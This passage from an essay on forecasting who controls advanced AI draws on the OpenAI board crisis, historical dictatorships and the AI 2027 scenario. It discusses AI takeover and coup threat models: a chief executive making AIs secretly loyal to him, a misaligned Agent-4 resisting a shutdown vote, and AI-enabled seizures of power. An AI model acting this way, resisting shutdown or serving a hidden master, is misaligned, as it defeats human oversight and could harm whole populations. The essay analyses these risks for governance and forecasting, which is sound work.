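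He gave this evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, which Musk co-founded. In a 52-page memo for the independent directors, he had accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. He didn't send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. At the trial in May 2026, Toner said that no single event had caused the dismissal. Fortune (2026) reports that she described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight.

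The four directors had enough votes to dismiss Altman, but they lost control of what followed. Executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return. Most employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Sutskever testified that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way. The directors also discussed merging with OpenAI's rival Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever recalled that Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks soon ended. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

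Sutskever had changed sides by then because he wanted to save the company. But with Altman and Brockman off the board, the directors still opposed reinstatement 3–1. The other three gave in because they had no way to keep employees from leaving. Under the agreement, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would have been particularly easy to misjudge, because someone who distrusts a leader may still refuse to help remove him. Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from her. A forecaster who knew this might have expected her to support the dismissal. But Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she wanted Altman to remain chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She testified that the company was at "catastrophic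 risk of falling apart".

The vote and the reversal are far better documented than the events on B-59, because people on both sides have described them under oath. Their motives and the truth of the accusations are harder to judge. Sutskever hadn't checked many of Murati's claims with the people involved, and said he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. He still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees.

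When Musk's lawyer put the directors' accusations to Altman, Altman mostly asked for the specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of them (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). The judge said the trial came down to whom the jurors would believe (Mint, *Musk, Altman Management Styles Come Under Fire at OpenAI Trial*). The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). But the suit concerned OpenAI's move away from its charitable mission, so the verdict doesn't show whether the directors were right about Altman.

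### Who can break a tie, refuse or reverse the decision

Drawing on these cases, a panel can check its forecast by asking who can break a tie, who can refuse to carry out the decision, and who can reverse it. The entries for the Oversight Committee are partly guesses, because Kokotajlo and colleagues don't describe its powers in detail.

| Case | Who can break a tie? | Who can refuse to carry out the decision? | Who can reverse it? |
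|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | The Emperor, if the prime minister asks him | Army officers | The Emperor and cabinet, until Japan disarms |
| B-59 | Unclear | The torpedo crew | Nobody, after a launch |
| OpenAI | Nobody, so Altman would have stayed | Employees and executives | The board |
| Oversight Committee | Perhaps the president | OpenBrain's staff, or Agent-4 itself | The president, or the committee at a later meeting |

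A committee vote to continue is more likely to hold than a vote to stop. If the committee votes to continue, the staff only have to keep working as before. If it votes to stop, engineers have to cut off a system that does much of their work, and Agent-4 may resist, as it does in AI Futures Project's later scenario. A vote to stop is also easier to undo. The committee can switch Agent-4 back on a week later, but if it votes to continue, it may soon depend on Agent-5 for its information.

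To include this in the forecast, the panel multiplies the chance of a vote by the chance that the decision holds. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the committee votes to slow down. If it does, there is an 80% chance that the staff comply, and if they comply, a 75% chance that nobody reverses the decision within three months. A vote to slow down then has a 60% chance of holding (0.8 × 0.75), so the chance that the committee votes to slow down and the decision holds is 24% (0.4 × 0.6).

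The 75% has to be conditional on the staff complying, because refusal by the staff can lead to a reversal. At OpenAI, the board reversed the decision because employees refused to accept it. A panel that treated refusal and reversal as independent could count the same employees' opposition twice.

Agent-4 might also go out of use without a vote to slow down. The president might break a tie in favour of stopping, or overrule a majority that wanted to continue:

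| Committee's decision | Chance | Chance that Agent-4 is out of use three months later | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 40% | 60% | 24% |
| Tie | 15% | 30% | 4.5% |
| Continue | 45% | 10% | 4.5% |
| Total | 100% | | 33% |

The vote still makes a large difference in this example. Agent-4 has a 60% chance of being out of use after a vote to slow down and a 10% chance after a vote to continue. That gap of 50 points would be 100 if every decision held, so the panel learns only about half as much about what happens to Agent-4 from knowing how a member will vote. A panel that has spent three weeks interviewing people about the committee should spend some of the fourth finding out what the engineers would do.

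A larger majority probably makes a decision more likely to hold, since staff and presidents find it easier to defy six people than ten. Suppose a decision to slow down has a 50% chance of holding with six votes, 70% with seven and 90% with eight or more. In the earlier committee, each member had a 55% chance of voting to slow down. The chance that this committee votes to slow down and the decision holds is 33% if votes are independent and 41% if members share evidence. A vote to slow down is about equally likely in both cases, but shared evidence makes large majorities more likely.

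The panel should also put a date in its question. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, but he was running the company again by the end of the month. Someone who had predicted the dismissal could still have been wrong about who would be in charge on 30 November. For anyone who cares how the scenario ends, "Will Agent-4 be in use on 1 January 2028?" is a better question than "Will the committee vote to stop it?"

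### Why people remember these cases

These cases show that a split among a few people can matter, but not how often it does, because they are famous for being dramatic. Few books are written about committees that agreed unanimously, or about 6–4 votes that made no difference because events forced the same outcome a month later.

Suppose that committees make 1,000 important decisions. Fifty are close, and ten of those have lasting effects. Writers cover eight of these ten and two of the other forty. Someone who reads all ten accounts may conclude that 80% of close votes have lasting effects, but the true figure is 20%. Close votes with lasting effects are only 1% of all the decisions.

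The Soviet submarines show this on a small scale. Four sailed for Cuba, each with a nuclear torpedo, and the Americans forced three to the surface. Burr and Blanton write that Captain Nikolai Shumkov of B-130 ordered his torpedoes prepared, including the nuclear one, to impress the political officer. He then told his subordinates that he had no intention of using it, because "we would go up with it if we did". This incident is much less famous than the one on B-59, but a forecaster needs both to understand how captains behave under such pressure.

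Retelling also changes the cases people remember. Orlov described a captain who consulted two officers, and popular accounts turned this into a vote with a lone dissenter. A panel that collects examples of pivotal votes will find more of them than there were, because a vote makes a better story than a conversation. Before counting an example, the panel should trace it to somebody who was present.

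A panel can get a better estimate by choosing its cases before it knows how they turned out. For example, it could list every chief executive fired by the board of a large technology company over ten years, then count how many were back within a month. If two out of sixty returned, the panel should start with a reversal rate of about 3% and raise it only for reasons specific to OpenBrain, such as that its employees have already protested once to keep their chief executive.

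## One ruler, a small group or many: forecasting who ends up in control

A forecast of whether Agent-4 will still be in use on 1 January 2028 doesn't cover who will command the systems that replace it. An earlier illustration gave a 27% chance that the committee votes to slow down and people keep control. That 27% includes outcomes in which control belongs to one dictator, to fifteen executives and officials, or to the voters of a working democracy.

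Under sole control, one person can override everyone else. Under small-group control, a committee or clique holds decisive power and outsiders can't remove it. Under distributed control, many independent people or institutions can block or replace those in charge. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* has small-group control because the AIs obey the Oversight Committee, even though elections continue.

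### Why the committee in *AI 2027* can't last

After the vote to slow down, the committee adds the heads of rival companies and more officials. Its members know that whoever commands the AIs could take over, and Kokotajlo and colleagues give them several safeguards against one another. Every member must approve any change to the Spec, the document that sets out the AIs' goals and rules. The whole committee's orders outrank those of any project leader. The AIs should refuse to help with unapproved attempts to change later AIs' goals. Members can also read logs of everything anyone in the project asks the AIs, so nobody can secretly get advice on outmanoeuvring a colleague.

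At first, researchers can also read the AIs' reasoning, which would expose a hidden loyalty to one person. This protection weakens quickly, and by April 2028 the researchers are relying on safety arguments and tests written mostly by AIs.

The 2028 election tests the safeguards. The AI could be the best campaign adviser in the world, and the members support different candidates. They agree to give both major parties the same access to it, and the election is mostly fair. They do this partly out of principle and partly because a member who objected to unequal access could go to the press.

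Kokotajlo and colleagues don't think a committee can hold this much power and keep leaving democratic politics alone. Cheap AI would help ordinary people find out who really runs their country, and they would demand that the committee hand its power to elected institutions. The members would then have to comply or use the AIs to undermine democracy. They could keep the public ignorant by allowing people only AIs that hide the truth, but Kokotajlo and colleagues count that as undermining democracy too.

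Some committee members may want to share power widely, and they can alert the press or Congress if colleagues plot against democracy. Congress could do little if every AI in government, industry and the armed forces opposed it. But if the committee is split, neither faction has all the AIs on its side, and members who don't want to defend the plot in public may switch sides. Control could then pass to Congress and later to the public. A larger committee is more likely to include people who care about outsiders, and some of them may be able to delay a power grab until the next election.

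Other members may be ambitious, have no moral qualms and expect to win. Some may have broken the law while rising to power and fear that AI investigators would find out if they lost their position. They could purge or overrule colleagues who object, or placate them with small concessions. A superintelligent adviser adds to the temptation because it might offer a nonviolent plan that is very unlikely to fail.

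The hopeful version depends on what the AIs do if the committee deadlocks. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that developers could train military AIs to stay out of a constitutional crisis or follow their best reading of the law. But a president could insist that military AIs obey him as commander-in-chief, and then he might win if the committee deadlocked.

Kokotajlo and colleagues call both outcomes plausible and give no probabilities. They expect the main struggle in 2028, because a superintelligent adviser would foresee it. By 2030 the members probably know whether their power is secure, even if nobody else does.

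### Counting controllers

A panel can use the effective number of controllers to describe how evenly people share power. The panel squares each person's share, adds the squares and divides 1 by the total. If ten people hold 10% each, the result is 1/(10 × 0.01), or 10. If one person holds 55% and nine others hold 5% each, it is 1/(0.3025 + 0.0225), or about 3.1.

The figure of 3.1 is misleading if the shares are votes and a simple majority decides. The member with 55% wins every time, and the other nine might as well stay at home. The Banzhaf index would give that member 100%. A panel should therefore add a second measure, the smallest number of people who can impose a decision together. It also helps to know the smallest number who can block one:

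| Committee | Effective number | Fewest who can impose | Fewest who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal members, six votes needed | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Ten equal members, all must agree | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| One with 55%, nine with 5%, majority needed | 3.1 | 1 | 1 |
| One with 55%, nine with 5%, two-thirds needed | 3.1 | 4 | 1 |

People who always vote together count as one controller. Suppose the enlarged Oversight Committee has fifteen members, including the president, and the other officials always vote with him because he can dismiss them. If the committee has five officials, counting him, and ten executives, he needs three executives' votes to reach a majority of eight. If it has ten officials and five executives, he already has a majority. Kokotajlo and colleagues allow for either committee, so their account leaves open whether majority voting would amount to sole control.

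The rule that every committee member must approve a change to the Spec protects the executives even from a president with ten votes. But it may also make the committee's power harder to give away. Handing control of the AIs to Congress would presumably require changing the Spec, which any member could block. If each of fifteen members independently had a 95% chance of agreeing, all would agree only 46% of the time.

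### How long a committee lasts

Suppose a committee has a 10% chance each year of being taken over by one of its members and a 15% chance of handing power to wider institutions. That leaves a 75% chance that it gets through each year unchanged, so its chance of lasting five years is 0.75^5, or 24%. Takeovers account for 10 of the 25 percentage points of yearly change, so 40% of such committees eventually end up under one ruler.

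| After | Still a committee | Sole control | Wider institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 75% | 10% | 15% |
| 3 years | 42% | 23% | 35% |
| 5 years | 24% | 31% | 46% |
| 10 years | 6% | 38% | 57% |
| Eventually | 0% | 40% | 60% |

(Some rows don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.)

The final 40% share depends only on the ratio between the yearly chances of a takeover and a handover. If both chances were a tenth as large, the average committee would last forty years instead of four, but 40% would still end under one ruler. The committee's instability affects only when the outcome arrives, so a panel that cares about the final outcome should study what makes a takeover more or less likely than a handover.

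Constant yearly chances don't fit *AI 2027*, where the struggle comes early. Suppose instead that the first year brings a 30% chance of a takeover and a 30% chance of a handover, and that the yearly chances then fall to 2% and 8%. The overall chance of sole control falls only from 40% to 38%. But a committee that has survived five years has just a 20% chance of ending in sole control, compared with 40% under constant chances. A few quiet years should therefore reassure the panel only if it believes the risk is concentrated early.

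The simple model also leaves out the possibility that the committee ends democracy and keeps ruling as a group, which Kokotajlo and colleagues think could last indefinitely. If the original committee also had a 5% chance each year of doing this, a third of such committees would end in sole control, half would hand power over, and a sixth would become permanent.

Handovers may not be permanent either. Suppose nobody can ever remove a ruler with loyal AIs, while wider institutions have a 1% chance each year of falling to one person. Because these losses are never reversed, the small annual risk adds up. With the original 10% and 15%, the chance of sole control after fifty years is about 62% rather than 40%.

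### How ruling groups became one-man regimes

Many small groups have shared power without fair elections, though none has commanded superintelligence. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik examines how dictators lost power outside any constitutional process between 1946 and 2008. Of the 303 cases he could classify, insiders removed the ruler in 205 and popular uprisings did so in 32. Another 30 rulers stepped down under public pressure for democracy, assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

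Insiders were therefore much more dangerous to these rulers than crowds. According to Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), about two-thirds of all leadership changes in dictatorships in this period broke official rules or established conventions, and about a third involved open violence.

None of these figures can replace the illustrative 10%, because they cover rulers who fell, and the panel needs to know how often one member of a ruling group defeats the rest. Removing a ruler may also fail to restore shared power. For example, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali pushed out Tunisia's president in 1987 and then ruled alone until 2011.

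Svolik's explanation of how a group loses control of its leader is more useful. The leader starts as the first among equals, as Stalin did, and takes slightly more power than his colleagues agreed to. No independent court can make him give it back, so they can deter him only by threatening to overthrow him. They can't be sure that a coup would succeed, so he may get away with it. After he has got away with it several times, he is too strong for them to stop. Svolik calls the regime a contested autocracy while colleagues can still threaten the leader, and an established autocracy once they can't. *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (Svolik 2009) also presents a formal model of the conflict.

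Suppose a leader needs four such grabs to become untouchable, and his colleagues have a 50% chance of stopping the first, 40% the second, 20% the third and 5% the fourth. His chance of completing all four is 23%, but once he has completed two, his chance of completing the rest is 76%. This fits Svolik's conclusion that one-man rule should be rare but should appear in every kind of dictatorship. In the Oversight Committee, an early grab might look like a minor request, such as a member asking for an exemption from the open logs on security grounds.

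A bigger committee won't necessarily stop a would-be ruler sooner. All the members benefit if somebody resists, but whoever resists takes the risk, so each may wait for the others.

Formal committees make power grabs easier to see. Svolik points out that regular meetings and fixed rules about membership and procedure let members see whether the leader is keeping to the agreement. They also make colleagues less likely to mistake a harmless act for a power grab and start a needless fight. Boix and Svolik (2009) note that even dictatorships without parties or legislatures often keep a small ruling council, and argue that such institutions make a regime more stable. The open logs in *AI 2027* would have a similar effect, provided the members can trust the AIs that help them read the logs.

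But a committee can survive after it has stopped sharing power. One of Svolik's examples is the Standing Committee of China's Politburo, which has existed since 1949. He cites historians who say that Mao listened to others in the system before 1958 but later overrode them. A forecaster who checked only that the committee still existed would have missed this change.

### Rulers who no longer need other people

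History may understate how permanent sole control would be, because past rulers needed soldiers to obey them even when their colleagues couldn't threaten them. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu sent his security forces against protesters in Bucharest. The protests spread, the army refused to go on using force, and he was under arrest within three days.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that AI could remove this need in three ways. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AIs that openly obey only them. They could have AIs built to be secretly loyal to them. Or they could keep the most capable AIs to themselves and use them to plan and carry out a takeover. Once in power, a ruler could replace even the allies who helped him get there. In the yearly model, AI could both raise the 10%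 and make sole control last.

Forethought thinks countermeasures could reduce the risk to very low levels. It recommends rules that forbid AIs from helping with a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, and security that holds even against a company's own executives. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that no one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. A determined leader might cancel some of these measures, but Forethought points out that he couldn't cancel all of them alone, and that he might never consider a coup if no easy opportunity arose.

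It also argues that powerful people should want such protections while none of them knows who would otherwise win. This argument weakens once someone is clearly ahead. In October 2027, when OpenBrain has the most capable AI in the country, its chief executive has much less reason to accept limits than he had two years earlier.

AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* explores this danger in the world of *AI 2027*. In this version, OpenBrain's AIs end up with the goals their developers intend, but outsiders can't reliably check what those goals are. OpenBrain has a large lead, and its chief executive wants power. He expects the government to push him aside, so in August 2027 he has the company's AIs made secretly loyal to him.

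The president creates the Oversight Committee later that year. Its members argue, vote and believe that they share control, but the AIs that carry out their decisions already serve one of them. If the committee had ten equal members and needed six votes to act, a panel using the two measures from the previous pages would count ten effective controllers and six people needed to impose a decision. The correct figure for both is one. The heads of rival companies suspect the truth, but the tests they demand reveal nothing, and the committee attributes their complaints to envy. The chief executive ends up holding the real power, like a shogun, while the president has a ceremonial role like the emperor's.

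Members of the AI Futures Project team put the probability of a chief executive becoming dictator in this way at between 2% and 20%, assuming AIs don't take over. People kept control in 43.5% of futures in the earlier illustration, so the overall probability would be roughly 1% to 9%. The team would give a higher figure if it counted takeovers by a small group.

A panel should give such a takeover a lower probability after a vote to slow down than after a vote against it. The AI Futures Project thinks a takeover is less likely if aligning AI proves so hard that the government has to organise a slowdown, because officials would then be watching the company. The probability should still be above zero, since in this scenario the chief executive acts before the committee exists.

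A reader commenting on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* doubts that secretly loyal AIs would make the plan likely to succeed. The reader starts from a very small chance that any company could rule the world, and thinks that multiplying the odds by ten would still leave success unlikely. For example, a 0.5% chance would become about 5%. That is within the team's range, so the two views may be closer than they sound. The reader also admits to knowing little about how much something like control of social media can shift political power.

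The chief executive also has a reason to hesitate, because from the outside a loyal AI looks just like a misaligned one that is using him and will turn on him later. The AI Futures Project hopes this will deter people, although someone who already fears losing everything may take the risk.

### Spreading AI over dozens of companies

The AI Futures Project expects that even if companies align their AIs, a tiny group or one person would command the world's only superintelligences for some months. *AI 2040* is its proposal for avoiding both this and a takeover by AI. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments reach a deal in 2029. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The countries also deliberately enter what the project calls "mutually assured compute destruction", which is modelled on nuclear deterrence but aimed at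 computing power.

The project recommends the deal but offers what follows it as a prediction, including that dozens of companies would stay independent. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader named Tóth Csaba argues that politicians would hardly leave superintelligence in private hands if they believed it was coming and was dangerous. He says the law already allows drastic intervention, and candidates competing to look tough on unpopular companies could promise to take them over. *AI 2027* partly supports him. In its slowdown ending, the president uses the Defense Production Act, which grants emergency powers over industry, to shut down the AI projects of five trailing companies.

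The number of companies can therefore overstate the number of controllers. Suppose forty companies have equal capability, with twenty in the United States, twelve in China and one in each of eight other countries. The effective number is 40 if the companies are independent, but only 2.9 if each government can command the companies on its territory.

Others may object that AI power will spread without any such plan. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch, a research group, that the price of a given level of AI ability falls about fifty-fold a year. In one scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, investment dries up and businesses take years to fit AI into complex work. Lagging companies would then have time to catch up, and nobody would soon have a superintelligence to command.

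But cheap access to last year's systems doesn't give people power over somebody who has this year's. Forethought argues that the gap between the two could widen sharply once AI does the research. Many people can also use a system that one person controls. In the story of the chief executive, businesses, officials and the armed forces all come to rely on Agent-5, and his influence grows with each new user.

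The disagreement is about whether rivals can catch up before the leader's position becomes permanent. The AI Futures Project accepts that a takeover is harder if several teams stay nearly level. In its scenario, OpenBrain is only three to six months ahead, and the competition ends because the government gives it the rivals' computing power. Anyone who expects AI power to spread by itself should also forecast whether a government would concentrate computing power this way.

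Wide distribution has its own dangers. In *AI 2027*, researchers ask an AI called Safer-3 for the most dangerous thing it could do, and it produces a plan that would probably destroy the biosphere. If dozens of organisations have such a system, any one of them could misuse it or let somebody steal it. Even one organisation that refuses to slow down would also put pressure on the rest.

The following illustration shows the trade-off. Assume that the risk of one holder taking over is 20% divided by the number of holders, and that each holder has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe through misuse. In the last column, enforced safeguards reduce that 0.5% to 0.05%:

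| Independent holders | Takeover | Misuse | Sum | Sum with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.5% | 20.5% | 20.1% |
| 6 | 3.3% | 3.0% | 6.3% | 3.6% |
| 40 | 0.5% | 18.2% | 18.7% | 2.5% |

Without safeguards, about six holders is best and forty is almost as bad as one, but safeguards make forty better than six. The numbers are invented, but they show why a proposal to involve dozens of companies needs enforceable limits on what each company can do. *AI 2040* includes such limits.

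People can also share control without giving everyone the most dangerous abilities. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest allowing some uses only while many people watch, helped by their own AIs. Forethought wants several independent groups to have access, and would accept a single central project only if other risks made it necessary. In both proposals, more people can block a dangerous use than can start one. Somebody must still decide who gets access, and anyone trying to become the sole ruler would want that role.

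### When the ruler's goals matter more than the number of rulers

Adding rulers doesn't automatically produce a more generous government. Suppose that each person who might hold power has the same chance of wanting to share it with the public, independently of the others:

| Each person's chance of wanting to share power | One ruler wants to | At least six of ten want to | At least one of ten wants to |
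|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 5% | 97% |
| 50% | 50% | 38% | Over 99% |
| 70% | 70% | 85% | Over 99% |

If most candidates for power are selfish, a committee that decides by majority is less likely to share power than one ruler chosen at random from the same people. The committee is more likely to share power if a single dissenter has some leverage, such as a veto or the ability to alert Congress. So the members' goals matter more than their number when they think alike or when dissenters have no leverage. After counting the people in control, a panel should ask what the least selfish of them could do alone.

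A sole ruler is unlikely to be a random choice, though. Someone who has plotted and purged his way to the top probably cares more about power than the colleagues he defeated did, so the 30% in the first row may be too high. The story of the chief executive starts with such a person.

One person's goals matter most when nobody can block or remove that person, as Jones and Olken's work on leaders' deaths also suggests. In the AI Futures Project's story, the dictator presides over peace, prosperity and better medicine. The project warns that the same events could instead lead to a police state or genocide, and that with luck they could turn out better. A profile of the chief executive in 2027 would be of limited help in predicting which outcome follows, because he founded OpenBrain hoping to cure diseases but becomes increasingly megalomaniacal as his power grows.

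A ruler's goals may matter less for ordinary comfort than for questions that people can't settle for themselves. After the slowdown ending, AI produces so much that even a fairly selfish government can afford a generous basic income. But somebody has to decide who owns the resources of space, what rights digital minds have, whether people may copy their own minds, and what a government may keep secret forever. Even a ruler who is kind in everyday matters could decide all of these alone.

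If the AIs are misaligned, the number of human rulers and their goals matter little. In the ending that follows the vote to continue, leaders and managers carry on with their work until the AI no longer needs them. A panel therefore needs a category for futures in which no human is in control.

All this bears on the vote on Agent-4. Take the earlier chances that people lose control after each vote, 70% and 40%, and suppose that when people keep control, 60% of the futures after a vote to continue end with one ruler, compared with 40% after a vote to slow down, because the slowdown brings more oversight:

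| | AI in control | One person | Wider institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a vote to continue | 70% | 18% | 12% |
| After a vote to slow down | 40% | 24% | 36% |

In this example, slowing down doubles the chance that people keep control. When they do keep it, they are more likely to share it, but the overall chance of a human dictatorship still rises from 18% to 24%. A committee member who feared a rival's dictatorship more than a misaligned AI could therefore look at the same forecast as his colleagues and vote to continue.

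## Judging such a forecast

A scenario forecast that leads to a vote and then splits into two endings makes several kinds of claims, and readers can check only some of them against what happens.

Anyone can score the dated claims that come before the branch point. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) lists some for 2026: the leading AI company will reach $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion, and by the end of the year AI will make its software research 1.9 times as fast. Company accounts and share sales can settle the revenue and valuation claims. The speed-up is harder to settle because nobody can watch the same company do the same research without AI.

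A forecast of how a committee will vote can be tested only if the committee votes. If it doesn't, the forecast is void rather than wrong. In the earlier chain of probabilities, a vote had a 14% chance of happening, so there was an 86% chance that the panel could never check its 60% forecast of a vote to continue. The panel should also define in advance what counts as a vote. Otherwise, if the president alone decides to keep using Agent-4, a panel that predicted a vote to continue will be tempted to claim success.

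Nobody can score the ending that doesn't happen. If six members vote to slow down, the world won't learn whether Agent-4 would have helped wipe out humanity. Researchers can still test some assumptions behind that ending, for example by deliberately giving a model bad goals and checking whether quick fixes remove the warning signs but not the goals.

Deadlines and wording also affect how a forecast is graded. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades a different AI forecast, marks a prediction of AGI by 2027 as open because 18 months remained. Vague wording is a bigger problem. *AI 2027* predicted that companies would "frequently" update their models, and its authors counted that as correct. A reader who commented on their grading had taken "frequently" to mean something like daily or weekly, and gave the prediction a B at best.

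### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is a common measure for yes-or-no forecasts. Take the probability that the forecaster gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. Lower scores are better. As an illustration, suppose three panels forecast whether the committee will keep using Agent-4, and the true chance is 60%:

| Forecast | Score if the committee continues | Score if it slows down | Average score |
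|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |

Over many such votes, the panel that gives the true chance does best, but a single vote can easily rank the panels wrongly. If the committee continues, the panel that said 90% wins by a wide margin, although its forecast was the worst of the three. A slowdown would make the 60% forecast look like a mistake, even though such forecasts should fail four times in ten.

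The panels at 50% and 60% are especially hard to tell apart because the better one scores only 0.01 better on average, while a single vote shifts the difference by about 0.1 in either direction. The expected lead would reach twice its standard error only after nearly 400 independent votes. No company will hold 400 votes like the one on Agent-4, so a panel has to earn trust on smaller questions. It could estimate the probability that the company will delay a product this year, that a safety researcher will resign in public, or that Congress will issue a subpoena.

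### How *AI 2027* has done so far

Most of the claims in *AI 2027* have dates but no probabilities, so the AI Futures Project didn't use Brier scores. When it graded the predictions for 2025, it asked how fast reality was moving compared with the story. For example, if the story has AI reach some level after twelve months and real systems take sixteen, the pace is 75%. The graders had made the predictions themselves. Here are some of their results:

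| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | It reached 74.5% |
| The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | OpenAI's reached about $20 billion |
| The most valuable AI companies are worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that much in October |
| The length of programming tasks that AI can do grows along a published curve | It grew at 66% of that pace, or 104% after the authors corrected an error in the curve |
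| The leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals | The top American companies were at most two months apart |

When the group averaged its results by category, it found that events were moving at 58–66% of the predicted pace, and it summarised this as roughly 65%. The average across all 15 predictions was 75%, and the median was 84%. The group prefers the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, where growth was mostly on pace. The same evidence therefore supports figures from 58% to 84%, depending on how one averages it, though the group deserves credit for leading with one of the less flattering ones.

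The 65% measures how late events were, not how many predictions came true. The group judged most of its descriptive predictions to be on pace but admits that some were easy. For example, its account of how companies train a model to follow written rules was already accurate when the group published the scenario.

Comparing *AI 2027* with other forecasts helps to show how hard the remaining predictions were. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of forecasts for that year. According to the AI Futures Project, which helped to write the analysis, respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to be 88% by the end of 2025, and it was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. *AI 2027* was also too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, but its revenue forecast was more accurate than theirs.

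Readers have argued over the individual grades. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, someone cited a grade of 80% for revenue. One of the graders replied that this figure averaged revenue, which was ahead of the story, with valuations, which had been moving at 44% of the predicted pace and had since caught up. In the grade for how much AI speeds up research, progress looks slow partly because the story's starting point was too high. The AI Futures Project explained that it had overestimated the speed-up in early 2025, before METR published a trial in which programmers worked more slowly with AI.

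By the summer of 2026 the group was using about 75% as its working figure. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave a range of 70–90%. The figure rose partly because the group stopped counting the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which had included the slow programming result, and the computing predictions for late 2025.

The August grading is also more informative about the vote, because it covers the story's politics. In the scenario, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together in mid-2026 and prioritizes acquiring computing power. The group doubts this happened, because it thinks it would have heard. OpenAI and Anthropic had not reached the level of security OpenBrain has in the story. The group's largest error was in predicting the share of the public that would name AI as an important issue, although it suspects it chose a poor survey to measure this. It was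 about right that Chinese models would be six months behind. So far, the scenario has been more accurate about revenue and technology than about governments and public opinion, both of which put pressure on the committee when it votes.

By November the group thought its story might have been too slow. METR had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, as Luisa Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) says that if those figures are right, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the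 most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. All the authors now expect an AI in 2027 that could replace a company's human researchers, assuming nobody deliberately slows down by much.

Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning for the 80% figure. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is much more sceptical. Using internal company figures, he estimates that the longest real research tasks AI can complete 80% of the time are about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He says the original *AI 2027* overestimated the length of such tasks more than a hundredfold. He also cites two economists who found that higher spending and other inputs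 explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, whereas METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause.

Naam acknowledges that AI 2027 expected tests to overstate what AI can do in real work, but the gap he finds is far larger than the tenfold gap people had assumed. His figures and METR's may both be right, since they measure different things. A system that can be trusted with only 16 minutes of work can still speed up a company's research if it does thousands of such jobs a day. But such a system is far less capable than Agent-4, which OpenBrain trusts with most of its research, and a committee would find the weaker system much easier to give up.

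Few people outside the project have graded the whole scenario. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) concluded at the end of September 2025 that every prediction for August had essentially come true, about a month late. The scenario came out only five months before the end of August, so a one-month delay means that events took six months to cover five months of the story, a pace of 83%. This check was also more generous than the scenario authors' own grading, since the best score on the programming test was still below the predicted 85% at the end of the year.

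FutureSearch compared Anthropic's model Mythos with Agent-2, a model in *AI 2027* that could probably survive and copy itself if it escaped. Mythos had not reached that level, but Anthropic held it back from general release, as the story's OpenBrain does with Agent-2. The comparison matters for this kind of forecast because *AI 2027* anticipated a company's choice as well as a trend. FutureSearch isn't an independent judge, though, since it supplied forecasts for the research behind the story.

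*What 2026 looks like* has a good reputation, but no independent party has graded it. Alexander, who had by then co-written *AI 2027*, wrote in Astral Codex Ten that somebody who missed the essay's date could take it for a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the years since. The essay gave few figures that can be scored, and people remember it partly because it did well. If fifty people had written such histories in 2021, readers in 2026 would probably praise the best one, whether its author was skilled or lucky.

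### The real decisions of 2026

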